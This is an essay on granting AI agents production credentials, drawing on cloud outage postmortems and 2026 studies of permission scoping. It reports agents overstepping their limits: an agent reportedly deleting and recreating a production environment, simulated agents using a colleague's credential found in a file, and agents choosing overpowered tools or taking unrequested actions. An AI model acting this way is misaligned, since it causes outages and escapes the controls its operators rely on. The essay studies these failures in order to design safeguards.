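# Lessons from infrastructure outages for granting AI agents production credentials

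## How people and AI agents get the power to change running systems

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Some companies let agents act on production, the live systems and data that customers depend on. Previously, only operators, the people who administer production systems, and ordinary programs whose code an operator could read in advance had that power. What access to production should an agent have, and what can we learn from past outages about that decision?

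Some of the largest cloud outages began when an authorised person ran a valid command. An AI agent with the same access can run the same command.

### Environments, credentials and permissions

Organisations usually run a copy of production, called staging, for tests. An engineer who wipes a database in staging loses an afternoon, but the same command in production may delete customers' orders. The separation helps only if staging and production also use different credentials. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practice at Google, recommends giving the test environment its own credentials so that a mistake in a test can't overwrite production data or bring down a production service.

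A credential is a secret or signed token that proves to a system who is making a request and what they may do. Examples include passwords and API keys, the long strings that programs send when they call another program's interface. The person, program or agent that a credential identifies is called a principal. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines the principal as the entity that receives authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability.

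A principal's permissions determine what it may do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as deleting a particular disk. A role is a named set of permissions that a person, program or agent can take on. A credential's scope is the set of actions, resources and environments it covers.

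An agent's credentials can allow far more than its task requires. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, where developers store code, with an older kind of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. But a token limited to that task would not let it do the next one, repairing a broken build, which requires writing code.

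Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Its opposite is standing access, which the holder keeps even when no task needs it. Wide standing access means a large blast radius, which is how much of a system one command or credential can damage.

### Three ways for an agent to end up with a credential

An agent can inherit its user's login. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in a post on its security blog that coding assistants run on the developer's own machine and use whatever credentials the developer has set up there. According to the post, developers often point the agent at their administrator login, a shared development role or even a production role. Whoever granted those permissions assumed that a person would use judgement about what to delete and when. The post gives no figures for how often this happens, and AWS sells the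 controls it recommends, but the mechanism isn't in doubt. When a user connects an agent to AWS's own server for agents by signing in, the agent acts with the user's existing identity and permissions and gets no additional ones.

When an agent inherits a user's credentials, accountability also becomes less clear, because the log lists the user as the principal whether the user or the agent typed the command. AWS's managed servers for agents mark each call, so a rule can treat the agent's requests differently from the person's. An agent that runs commands directly in a terminal bypasses those servers, so its calls lack the marker.

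The alternative is to give the agent its own role, which is usual when the agent runs on the company's servers rather than on somebody's laptop. In AWS's hosting service for agents, that role applies to every operation the agent performs, and the service's settings can't narrow it for a single call. To narrow it, the agent's code can request temporary credentials with an extra policy. Those credentials allow only what both the role and the policy allow, so if the role can delete disks but the policy is read-only, the agent can only read with them.

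Finally, an agent can come across a credential in a file. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes simulated coding sessions in which an agent had to push code to a shared repository and open a request for review. The agent's own credential failed, but a nearby file contained a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Three recent models had 100 runs each, and each model used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of them. These counts probably understate how often an agent uses a credential it has seen, because in several runs the agent never ran a command that would have displayed it. However, the accounts were not real, since a second language model played the user and wrote the tools' replies, and the target was a code repository rather than production.

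Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause a deployment to do, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. By that measure, a forgotten key is part of the agent's access as soon as the agent can read the file containing it, even if the agent's official role is very limited.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, Maya, an operator at a company that sells concert tickets, types, "Remove the unused disk in staging." Her agent, which has its own role, lists the staging disks, finds one called `reports-test` that no server has used since spring, and sends a request to delete it.

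According to *How IAM works*, AWS's guide to its permission-checking service, a request contains the action, the resource, the principal, and data about the environment (network address, time) and about the resource, such as its labels. It does not include Maya's sentence. Access tokens have the same gap. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the task's purpose or which documents it concerns, and doesn't expire when the task is done.

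The system first checks the requester's identity (authentication) by matching the credential to a principal that the account trusts. If it finds no match, it normally rejects the request.

The permission check, or authorisation, comes next. AWS denies requests by default. A policy must explicitly allow the deletion, and so must any limits the organisation has placed on top. An explicit denial anywhere overrides every permission. Maya's company might have written a policy that lets this role delete disks labelled "staging". The agent's request passes. It would also pass if a colleague had mistakenly put the staging label on a production disk, since the check uses no other information about the disk.

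Some systems add a further stage. In Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, a request that passes both checks then goes through admission control, a set of modules, any one of which can reject a request to create, change or delete something. The modules don't act on requests that only read data.

The system then executes the command and deletes the disk. None of the checks covered whether anything still needed it. If nothing did, the deletion does no harm. If a monthly report did, the report fails at the end of the month and somebody spends a day finding out why. A catastrophic command, one that destroys production data or takes down a whole service, goes through the same steps as this small deletion.

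The controls that people propose for agents act at different points on the path from a request to a change. Least privilege takes effect at the permission check, but its protection depends mostly on how somebody wrote the role beforehand. If the role covers only staging, the check rejects a request to delete a production disk, provided the disk is labelled correctly.

A short-lived credential expires after a set time, usually minutes or hours, and the identity check then rejects any request that uses it. Access can last longer than a single token, though, because some tokens renew automatically. When a user signs in for an agent, AWS issues access tokens that last up to an hour but renew automatically while a second token, the refresh token, remains valid. If an administrator revokes the refresh token, the current access token still works until it expires, unless the administrator also adds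 a rule that blocks the session.

Second-party approval means that a change runs only after someone or something other than its author agrees, usually just before execution. The idea is old. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which allows for human judgement about whether the access is needed. Organisations can also require approval much earlier, when a person or agent joins a group with production access. Barrett and colleagues prefer approval of a specific, narrow action where possible, because the approver then better understands what they are agreeing to. For emergencies, they describe break-glass access, which bypasses the normal controls. They want it limited to a few people, closely monitored whenever it is used, and tested regularly to make sure it still works.

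Undo reverses a change after it has been executed. It usually takes the form of soft delete, which hides data but keeps it recoverable for a set period before the system erases it. Nobody has to foresee the mistake, but somebody has to notice it before the period ends, and recovering the data doesn't make up for the time the service was down.

### Wrong orders and extra steps

Two different things can go wrong with Maya's agent, and it is easy to run them together because the damage looks the same.

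Suppose Maya tells the agent to delete a production disk, `seating-2`, because she wrongly believes a colleague moved the seating plans off it last month. The agent deletes the disk, and the website can no longer sell numbered seats. This is a mistaken instruction, in which a person gives a wrong order and a system or agent carries it out as given.

Now suppose Maya asks the agent to remove only the staging disk. The agent removes it, sees that `seating-2` has had little traffic this week, and deletes that disk too, to save money. The second deletion is an unrequested action, a step that nobody asked the agent to take.

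*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the second failure. An action is overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place that the testers marked as sensitive beforehand. What a prompt implicitly authorises can be unclear. A request to delete a disk surely covers detaching it from a server first, but two careful operators could disagree about whether it covers deleting the disk's backups, and the agent has to guess. *SNARE* (2026) defines overeager behaviour as completing the stated task and also performing unauthorised actions, so a test that checks only for completion would mark such a run as a success.

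(A plain slip, where the agent means to delete `reports-test` and names `seating-2`, fits neither description neatly. It is closer to the unrequested action, since Maya's order was sound and the deletion lies outside what she authorised.)

In both of Maya's cases, the permission check can receive the same request, with the same principal, action and resource. Whether a control helps depends on what it compares that request with. A role that grants only the permissions a task needs stops the agent's extra deletion, because a task in staging needs no permission over `seating-2`. But it has to allow the mistaken instruction, because the task is to delete `seating-2`. Least privilege does catch mistaken instructions that cross a boundary, as when Maya means to name a staging disk but names a production one.

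How well an approval step works depends on who approves. If the agent has to ask Maya, she will probably refuse a deletion she didn't order, as long as she reads the request, but she will approve one she ordered by mistake. A colleague who knows where the seating plans are could stop either. An expiring credential helps only if the bad command comes after it expires, so it does almost nothing about a mistaken instruction and helps only partly against an agent that keeps finding more to do. Soft delete works equally well in both cases, unless the agent also purges the recoverable copy.

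### What a postmortem can show

Most of what outsiders know about outages comes from postmortems, which are organisations' written accounts of an outage, its causes and its repairs. A good postmortem gives the sequence of events: who ran what, with which access, what the system did next, and how long recovery took. A reader can then consider whether a narrower role or a second person would have stopped the command. The postmortem also records which repairs the organisation chose, but this doesn't show whether they work.

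Barrett and colleagues note that if a log shows only that someone opened an interactive session with broad powers, it gives little idea of what the person did in it, and that a full transcript can also be hard to audit.

The larger gap is that postmortems don't show how often a risky command does catastrophic damage. That rate is the number of times the command did such damage, divided by the number of times anyone ran it. A postmortem adds one to the numerator but doesn't supply the denominator. Suppose two companies each lose a database to the same deletion command in the same year. If one runs the command 50 times a year and the other 50,000 times, their rates are 2% and 0.002%, but their postmortems could be identical. Uneventful runs produce no postmortem, and neither do most near misses. Barrett and colleagues ask readers how many of the manual commands they use during an emergency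 are one typo or one bad paste away from an outage. That number would be useful for both operators and agents, but it would have to come from records of ordinary work.

So the outages can show whether a particular control would have blocked a particular command, but they are much weaker evidence of how much risk an agent adds.

### Five views on what access an agent should get

Some people would give an agent the same access as the operator it works for. Others would give it only the permissions its task needs. A third approach is to issue a credential for a single task and let it expire when the task ends. A fourth is to let the agent prepare any change but require a second party to approve dangerous ones before they run, except under emergency ("break-glass") access. A fifth is to build the systems so that, by default, anyone can undo what an operator or an agent does.

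## The case for giving an agent the same access as its operator

Giving an agent its operator's access is the easiest arrangement to set up because nobody has to write a new role. The agent also never gets stuck halfway through a repair because its role lacks a permission. AWS apparently worked this way with its own AI tools in late 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that AWS treated the tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions.

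One argument for giving an agent its operator's access, and a stronger one than convenience, is that an agent is just another tool. A script also runs with the access of whoever starts it, and a script with a bad loop can delete a thousand disks before anyone notices. If Maya's agent holds only Maya's credentials, it can't reach anything she couldn't already reach, so the worst possible outcome for the ticket company is no worse than it was before she installed the agent.

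A badly configured role is also dangerous no matter who holds it. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) reported that a typo brought down Amazon's storage service in Northern Virginia and caused problems for companies such as Slack and Trello. No AI agent was involved. If one wrong command can do that much damage, denying agents the role doesn't prevent the same mistake by anyone who still has it.

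Refusing an agent write access can prolong an outage, because an agent that may only read can't repair anything. Suppose Maya's site goes down at 3 a.m. after a faulty release. A read-only agent finds the release in five minutes, but customers wait another forty while Maya wakes up, logs in and rolls it back. With her access, the agent could have rolled it back itself. A narrow role can cause the same delay if whoever defined it didn't foresee the fault. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, similarly notes that many users feel human review defeats the purpose of automation, because their agents are always waiting for somebody.

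### How much faster agents make repairs

The most careful measurement comes from Google. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe the tools of its site reliability engineers, the staff who keep its services running. When an incident begins, one tool reads the monitoring data, the logs and the records of similar incidents, and suggests a probable cause to the engineer on call. In an A/B test, which compares work with the tool to work without it, this information alone cut the mean time to mitigate by 10%. (Mitigating an incident means stopping the harm to users, which can happen well before anyone fixes the underlying fault.)

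Another tool builds a dashboard for each incident. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit it with a reduction of about 44% for the incidents it supports but don't explain how they measured this. Engineers can also start repairs from the dashboard, so some of the gain may come from quicker action rather than quicker diagnosis.

In both cases a person still decides on the repair. Google also has an agent, AI Operator, that can make the change itself. It picks up an alert, investigates several possible causes at once, chooses a mitigation, and investigates again if the alert doesn't clear. It acts alone on minor incidents, but for critical operations an engineer has to accept its suggestion first. It has run across thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report its repair times, which are necessary to support this argument.

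Amazon's figures have the same gap. When AWS released its DevOps Agent for general use in March 2026, it reported that customers in the trial period had cut their time to resolution by up to 75%, a best-case figure based on the customers' own numbers. At Western Governors University, an online university, engineers resolved a disruption in 28 minutes, against an estimated two hours without the agent. The agent's contribution was to trace the fault to the configuration of one function. At Zenchef, which makes software for restaurants, an investigation took 20 to 30 minutes instead of an estimated one to two hours, and the team then passed the findings to the responsible engineer. Another customer told AWS that its average recovery time for infrastructure incidents fell from 9.07 hours to 3.25 after it gave the agent access to its logs.

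These gains come mostly from reading, so a read-only agent can shorten an outage. People spend much of an outage looking for the cause, and an agent can help with that without permission to change anything. But it can't remove the forty minutes it takes Maya to wake up and log in.

Microsoft has published the closest thing to a figure for that remaining part. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, reports that the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts websites, cut its time to mitigation from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone to 3 minutes with the company's agent. That is about 800 times faster, and it is hard to believe that the two figures cover similar incidents. Perhaps many of the older incidents sat in a queue, a few very long ones pulled up the average, or the agent got the routine ones, but AbdulAziz gives no breakdown. One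 engineer he quotes praises the agent for dealing with quota requests, which people used to process by hand, but that work, though useful, doesn't involve repairing a broken system.

AbdulAziz also reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously in nine months and saved developers 50,000 hours. A month earlier, Microsoft had put the saving at over 20,000 hours every month. Both figures can be true only if most of the saving came near the end of the nine months. By August, Microsoft (2026) was reporting more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, but it described the agent as "processing" them, which may mean only that it investigated them.

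According to Microsoft's documentation, users can have the SRE Agent automate any operation they perform through Azure's command line, so its access can be close to the operator's own. But Microsoft also describes the agent as performing repairs "on behalf of and with approval of the user", so a person still decides, at least in that mode. GeekWire reports that another Microsoft agent, the Azure Copilot Observability Agent, won't restart resources or change configurations.

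The repairs that Google's engineers mention, such as rolling back a release, moving traffic away from a fault or adding capacity, are a small part of what an operator can do, and deleting an environment is very different from the usual repairs. The need for such repairs is a decent case for giving agents some write access, but a weak one for giving them everything the operator has.

### The Cost Explorer disruption of December 2025

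If the Financial Times' sources are right, an agent at Amazon deleted an environment for AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The newspaper's February 2026 account relied on four people familiar with the matter. As The Decoder summarises it, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally have required one.

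*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) describes the change as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, AWS's service for building a group of resources from a template. Quinn doesn't name a source, but his description would fit the quotation.

Amazon published a rebuttal almost at once, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and arguing that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also stressed that the event affected only one service in one of its 39 Regions (the geographic areas into which AWS divides its cloud), did not affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer enquiries. In other replies reported by The Decoder, Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the involvement of AI tools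 was a coincidence.

The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change or that it deleted an environment. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration to compare with the 13 hours. A smaller disagreement is about how much of AWS was affected. Quinn objects that "one of 39" understates an event that took down Cost Explorer for AWS's whole mainland China partition, while Amazon told The Decoder that it affected one of the two Regions there.

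Amazon mainly disputes the cause. If the newspaper's account is accurate, the disruption required both the broad role and Kiro's choice to delete. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen differently. Calling one of them the cause and the other a coincidence is then mostly a decision about blame.

Amazon argues more convincingly that a person could have done the same. That is surely true, but a company deciding on access needs to know how likely a person and an agent with the same role each are to do it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

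Neither account includes what the engineers asked Kiro to do. If they told it to rebuild the environment, the deletion followed from a mistaken instruction, but if they asked for a small fix, the deletion was unrequested. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for authorisation first. If it did, somebody agreed to the deletion, and if it didn't, somebody had changed the default. A full postmortem would include these details, which matter a lot for choosing a control.

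The newspaper's sources also described a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon first replied that the event hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. In these replies, Amazon disputed where the event happened but didn't deny that it happened. Because there is no public account of what the agent did, the second incident is weak evidence for either side.

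### Does the safeguard fit Amazon's explanation?

After the December event, Amazon added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder considers these hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That depends on what the peer review covers, which Amazon's wording leaves unclear.

If a second person now reviews who gets production access, the rule fits Amazon's explanation that the fault was a role with too many permissions. A reviewer might have spotted the problem before anyone used the role. If a second person reviews each change, the rule also guards against bad decisions by whoever holds the role, which suggests that Amazon was worried about more than permissions. Either version could apply to both people and agents, and Amazon's wording doesn't mention AI. Quinn, however, describes the rule as covering AI-generated changes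 to production. If he is right, Amazon has conceded that agents need an extra safeguard.

The newspaper's account makes Amazon's position harder to defend. If AWS normally required a second person's approval, but engineers who handed the work to an AI tool didn't need it, then Kiro had more freedom than a person doing the same job, and the new rule closed a gap in the controls on agents. In that case, AWS never really tested equal access.

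AWS has since moved away from shared access in the products it sells. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS announced a service in December 2026 that gives every agent its own identity and credentials. Another new service, Greenlight, denies agents access to tools and network destinations until a team allows it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). A shared version of Kiro for whole teams also has its own identity and permissions. Companies sell what worried customers will buy, so these products are not an admission about Cost Explorer, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that an agent is just another tool.

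### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Three weeks after its first rebuttal, Amazon had a similar argument about its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, CNBC and the Financial Times both saw internal documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the outages. CNBC also reported that a senior vice president had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

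Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. That is hard to reconcile with "controlled friction", unless the friction takes another form, such as automatic checks.

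If Amazon's version is right, the incident slightly supports the case for equal access. The tool needed no write access to do harm, because a person with that access acted on its advice. Amazon said its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have, an explanation that again puts the fault in the systems rather than the tool.

### What permissions written for people take for granted

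Operators often have permissions that would be disastrous if used carelessly. Companies accept this because people are cautious in ways that aren't written into any policy. An engineer about to delete an environment may pause over the word "delete", wonder whether anyone still uses the environment, and ask a colleague. She also works slowly, so someone may notice her first mistake before she makes the tenth. The main objection to equal access is that an agent would have the same permissions but lack this caution.

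AWS concedes that agents build things quickly and don't double-check them, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano* (2026). Techstrong.it points out that an agent's speed also gives people less time to prevent an error. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that even a tiny error rate becomes serious over a thousand steps.

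Maya's agent can't do anything that Maya couldn't do, so equal access leaves the worst outcome the same. But it may make that outcome more likely, because the agent might do things that Maya could do but never would.

Defenders of equal access can reply that a role isn't very safe if it depends on its holder's caution, and that it should be fixed for everyone. People's caution fails too. Tired operators mistype commands, and the engineer at Amazon trusted advice from an outdated wiki. Removing the role's most destructive permissions would protect the company from both operators' and agents' mistakes.

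It is a good reply, and Google has gone a long way in this direction. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want infrastructure tools that can't take down production on their own, whoever calls them. For example, an agent can't directly run a script to drain a cell, which means moving traffic away from one group of machines. It has to send the request through a control system, which checks that the request relates to an open incident, that no other action conflicts with it, and that the remaining machines can carry the extra traffic. The system also does a dry run, which predicts the effects without making the change. If the risk looks too high, an engineer has to approve the request. The capacity check and the overall rate limits apply equally to people and agents.

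Google tries to make its tools safe for every caller, but its engineers still rule out giving agents the same access as their developers. An agent must not use the standing credentials of the developers who built it, because a single bad prompt could then bring down Google's serving systems worldwide. Each agent needs its own identity, gets access only on demand, and runs under rate limits written specifically for agents. Google also reserves some actions for humans.

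The strength of the objection depends on how much damage people prevent by hesitating, which postmortems can't settle because they leave out most near misses.

Narrowing the role for everyone also has a practical limit, because somebody has to be able to rebuild a broken environment, and sometimes that means deleting it first. If a company narrows the shared role until it is safe for an agent that doesn't hesitate, its operators lose powers they occasionally need, but if it leaves those powers in, the agent has them too. The company can avoid this by writing two roles, or by attaching conditions to dangerous commands that only the agent has to meet, but either way the agent and its operator no longer have equal access.

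## The case for limiting what an agent may do to what its task needs

If an agent gets its own role, somebody has to decide which permissions the role includes. The usual principle is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975 as "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It limits the damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks, so it matters for outages even when nobody intends harm.

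Few organisations limit permissions to what a single job needs. An operator may restart a server, resize a database and respond to an outage in one day, and somebody would have to write, check and later withdraw a set of permissions for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, describes broad roles as a compromise that companies accepted because doing this for every task took too much time and coordination. A role therefore covers whatever its holder might need, and most of those permissions go unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several clouds, in which people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held.

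Noyan argues that agents make the compromise unnecessary, and suggests that in this one respect they are easier to govern than employees. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions it needs before the agent starts. That takes milliseconds, whereas an employee would have to wait for an administrator to answer a ticket.

I'm not sure that being able to read a task in advance is enough to keep its permissions narrow. GitHub workflows, scripts that build and test code automatically, are also text that anyone can read before they run. Yet Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 such workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Narrow permissions were possible, but somebody had to take the trouble to write them. Noyan's proposal is more promising because software would write them for every task without anyone asking.

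### How well can software predict what a task needs?

Noyan tested the idea on an imaginary company with six departments. The test used 600 written tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. First, the permission must fall within the department's fixed limit, which works like an ordinary role. Second, a classifier, a small language model trained for this one job, must predict that the task requires it. Third, granting it must not create a combination that a short list of rules forbids as dangerous, such as reading the database and making web requests in the same task. Departments whose work involves both are exempt from that rule. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks, which took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor, and tested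 it on the other 100.

To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each permission 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so that a task with all 15 permissions scores 31 points, and then calculated the share of those points that the system removes. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. Few companies give every permission to every task, so the ceiling is a fairer baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the risk that remained under the ceiling.

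These percentages also count the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. At the settings that Noyan recommends, the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks, and a stricter setting raised this to 27%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and the classifier's average precision, the share of its grants that tasks needed, should be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose commercial model that saw only six examples, withheld necessary permissions from 11% of tasks at its standard setting, but it also granted more unnecessary ones.

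The forbidden combinations made no difference while the classifier was working. When Noyan removed the classifier and applied them to the department ceilings, they cut the weighted risk in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For example, one rule blocked the data department's web requests because the department could also read uploaded files, even when a task involved no uploaded file.

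The experiment has large gaps. A language model generated the tasks, the same six departments appear in both the training and test data, and every task is legitimate, so nobody tried to fool the classifier. Noyan concedes that an attacker who can change a task's description can make the classifier grant too much access. A mistaken instruction has the same effect, because even a perfect classifier would grant whatever access the written task requires.

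A quarter of the classifier's unnecessary grants were of one permission, reading the database. Noyan attributes these errors to the permission itself, which covers both harmless and sensitive data. Even a better classifier couldn't grant access to one without the other, so the next improvement would have to come from splitting the permission.

### Why not let the agent choose the gentler tool?

Instead of limiting an agent's permissions, a company could give it several tools and trust it to pick the least powerful one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs. Any of the six can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the personnel system, which checks and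 logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

In the test scenarios, the first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call would succeed. Six of the eleven models turned to a more powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, before trying all the ordinary tools. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks produced some of the highest rates, such as 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

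Errors made the use of overpowered tools much more common. GPT-5.2 began with one in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. This is worrying for production because companies often want an agent's help when something is already failing.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. But on most of the models that improved, the agent still used the powerful tool after trying the remaining ordinary ones. Labels and a written instruction to prefer least privilege worked better together. With both, one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, completed 51.1%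 of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used the powerful tools in that experiment, but without labels or the extra instruction, it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many operators would be happy with that behavior on a production database.

Neither experiment used real systems or the newest flagship models, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current agent would do at a particular company. They suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the agent's choice, or on written instructions to choose well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains why such instructions are weak. It compares an agent to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the agent's tools to system calls,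 which are a program's requests for the operating system to do something on its behalf. An operating system checks system calls itself, whereas the text files that tell an agent how to behave only influence what the language model writes next, and later text can override them. A dependable limit has to be enforced by the software that carries out the agent's calls, or by the system that receives them.

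### Five places to set a limit

Suppose Maya tells her agent, "Mark the unpaid reservations for the 14 March concert as expired." The production database contains about 300 of them. A company can limit the agent at several points while it does this work.

| Where the limit applies | A policy for this task | A mistake it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | Show `read_rows` and `update_rows`. Hide `delete_rows`, `drop_table` and `run_sql`. | The agent deletes the reservations instead of marking them. |
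| Whether a call may run now | Allow `update_rows` only after a count of the matching rows, and never during a restore from backup. | The agent changes rows that the restore then overwrites. |
| Which arguments a call may carry | Allow changes only in `reservations`, only for the 14 March concert, only from "unpaid" to "expired", and to at most 400 rows in the whole task. | The agent leaves out the concert and expires every unpaid reservation. |
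| What data comes back | Return reservation numbers, concert dates and statuses, but no names, card details or free-text notes. | The agent finds a password in a note and uses it. |
| What a sub-agent receives | Let a helper that checks the count read rows for this concert only, with no right to pass that access on. | The helper "corrects" rows that it only had to count. |

Hiding tools is probably the easiest of these measures. AgenTRIM, a research system described by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, restricts which tools an agent sees at each step. But an agent with a terminal and the database password can delete a table without using any of those tools. The database has to reject the command, so the agent's database account needs the same limits.

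Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide on permission at each tool call, because only then does it know the operation, the target and the arguments together. Granting a broad credential at the start of the session means deciding too early. However, their review of 89 sources lists enforcing permissions at each call among the main unsolved problems.

In Maya's case, the limit on arguments does the most to prevent a catastrophe. An update without the right condition can change every row in a table, even when the tool, role and database are all correct. This limit is also the hardest to write, because somebody has to know that 400 rows is a sensible maximum. The company could let the agent count the rows and set the maximum from that, but if the agent counts the wrong rows, the limit will allow it to change them.

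Limiting the data returned to an agent mostly protects privacy, but it can also help prevent destructive commands. In Lim and Neo's simulated sessions, the agents couldn't have used a colleague's credential if the system had removed it from the file's contents before returning them.

Sub-agents need a separate rule because they can have their own credentials. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-built system, authority only shrinks as one agent hands work to another. Otherwise, Maya's agent could get around its limits by delegating to a sub-agent with broader permissions.

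### The Amazon S3 outage of February 2017

Many other services depend on S3, Amazon's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, S3's billing system in Northern Virginia was running slowly on the morning of 28 February 2017, and the S3 team was looking for the cause.

At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member following an established written procedure for routine work ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem used by billing. They entered one input incorrectly, and the command removed many more servers than intended, including some that supported two other subsystems.

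S3's index records where every object in the region is stored, and S3 needs it to fetch, list, save or delete anything. The placement subsystem finds space for new objects and can't work without the index. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't serve requests in the meantime. The failure spread to services that relied on S3 in the region, including AWS Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand. Customers also had trouble starting new virtual servers.

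The restart took longer than the team expected. AWS hadn't completely restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since then. The index began to answer some requests at 12:26 p.m. and recovered fully at 1:18. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54, more than four hours after the command, and some other services then had a backlog to clear. The tool for updating the status of individual services on AWS's public dashboard depended on S3, so for the first two hours AWS posted updates on Twitter instead.

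A narrower role wouldn't have prevented this outage. The person was authorised to remove servers as part of the job, and the playbook called for the command. Permissions based on the task would also have allowed the command, because the task was to remove servers. Least privilege would have helped only if it had also restricted the command's arguments, such as how many servers it could remove.

A limit on the command's arguments might have stopped it, but that depends on which input was wrong, and AWS doesn't say. A maximum number of servers would have worked if it had been close to the intended number. For example, a limit of 20 stops somebody who types 50 instead of 5, but not somebody who types 15. A rule that allowed removals only from the subsystem named in the playbook looks stronger, because it could have protected the index and placement servers no matter what number was entered.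 That rule would have needed accurate records of which subsystems each server supported.

Either limit also has to come from somewhere other than the mistyped command. In 2017, the operator entered the inputs directly, so the tool had nothing to compare them with. If an operator instead asks an agent to "remove four billing servers", the request exists separately from the command the agent writes. Software could set a maximum of four from the request and reject a command to remove forty. The check would not catch the operator's own mistake of typing "forty" in the request, because the limit would then be forty as well.

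The maximum should cover the whole task, since an agent that may remove four servers per call can remove forty in ten calls. After the outage, AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

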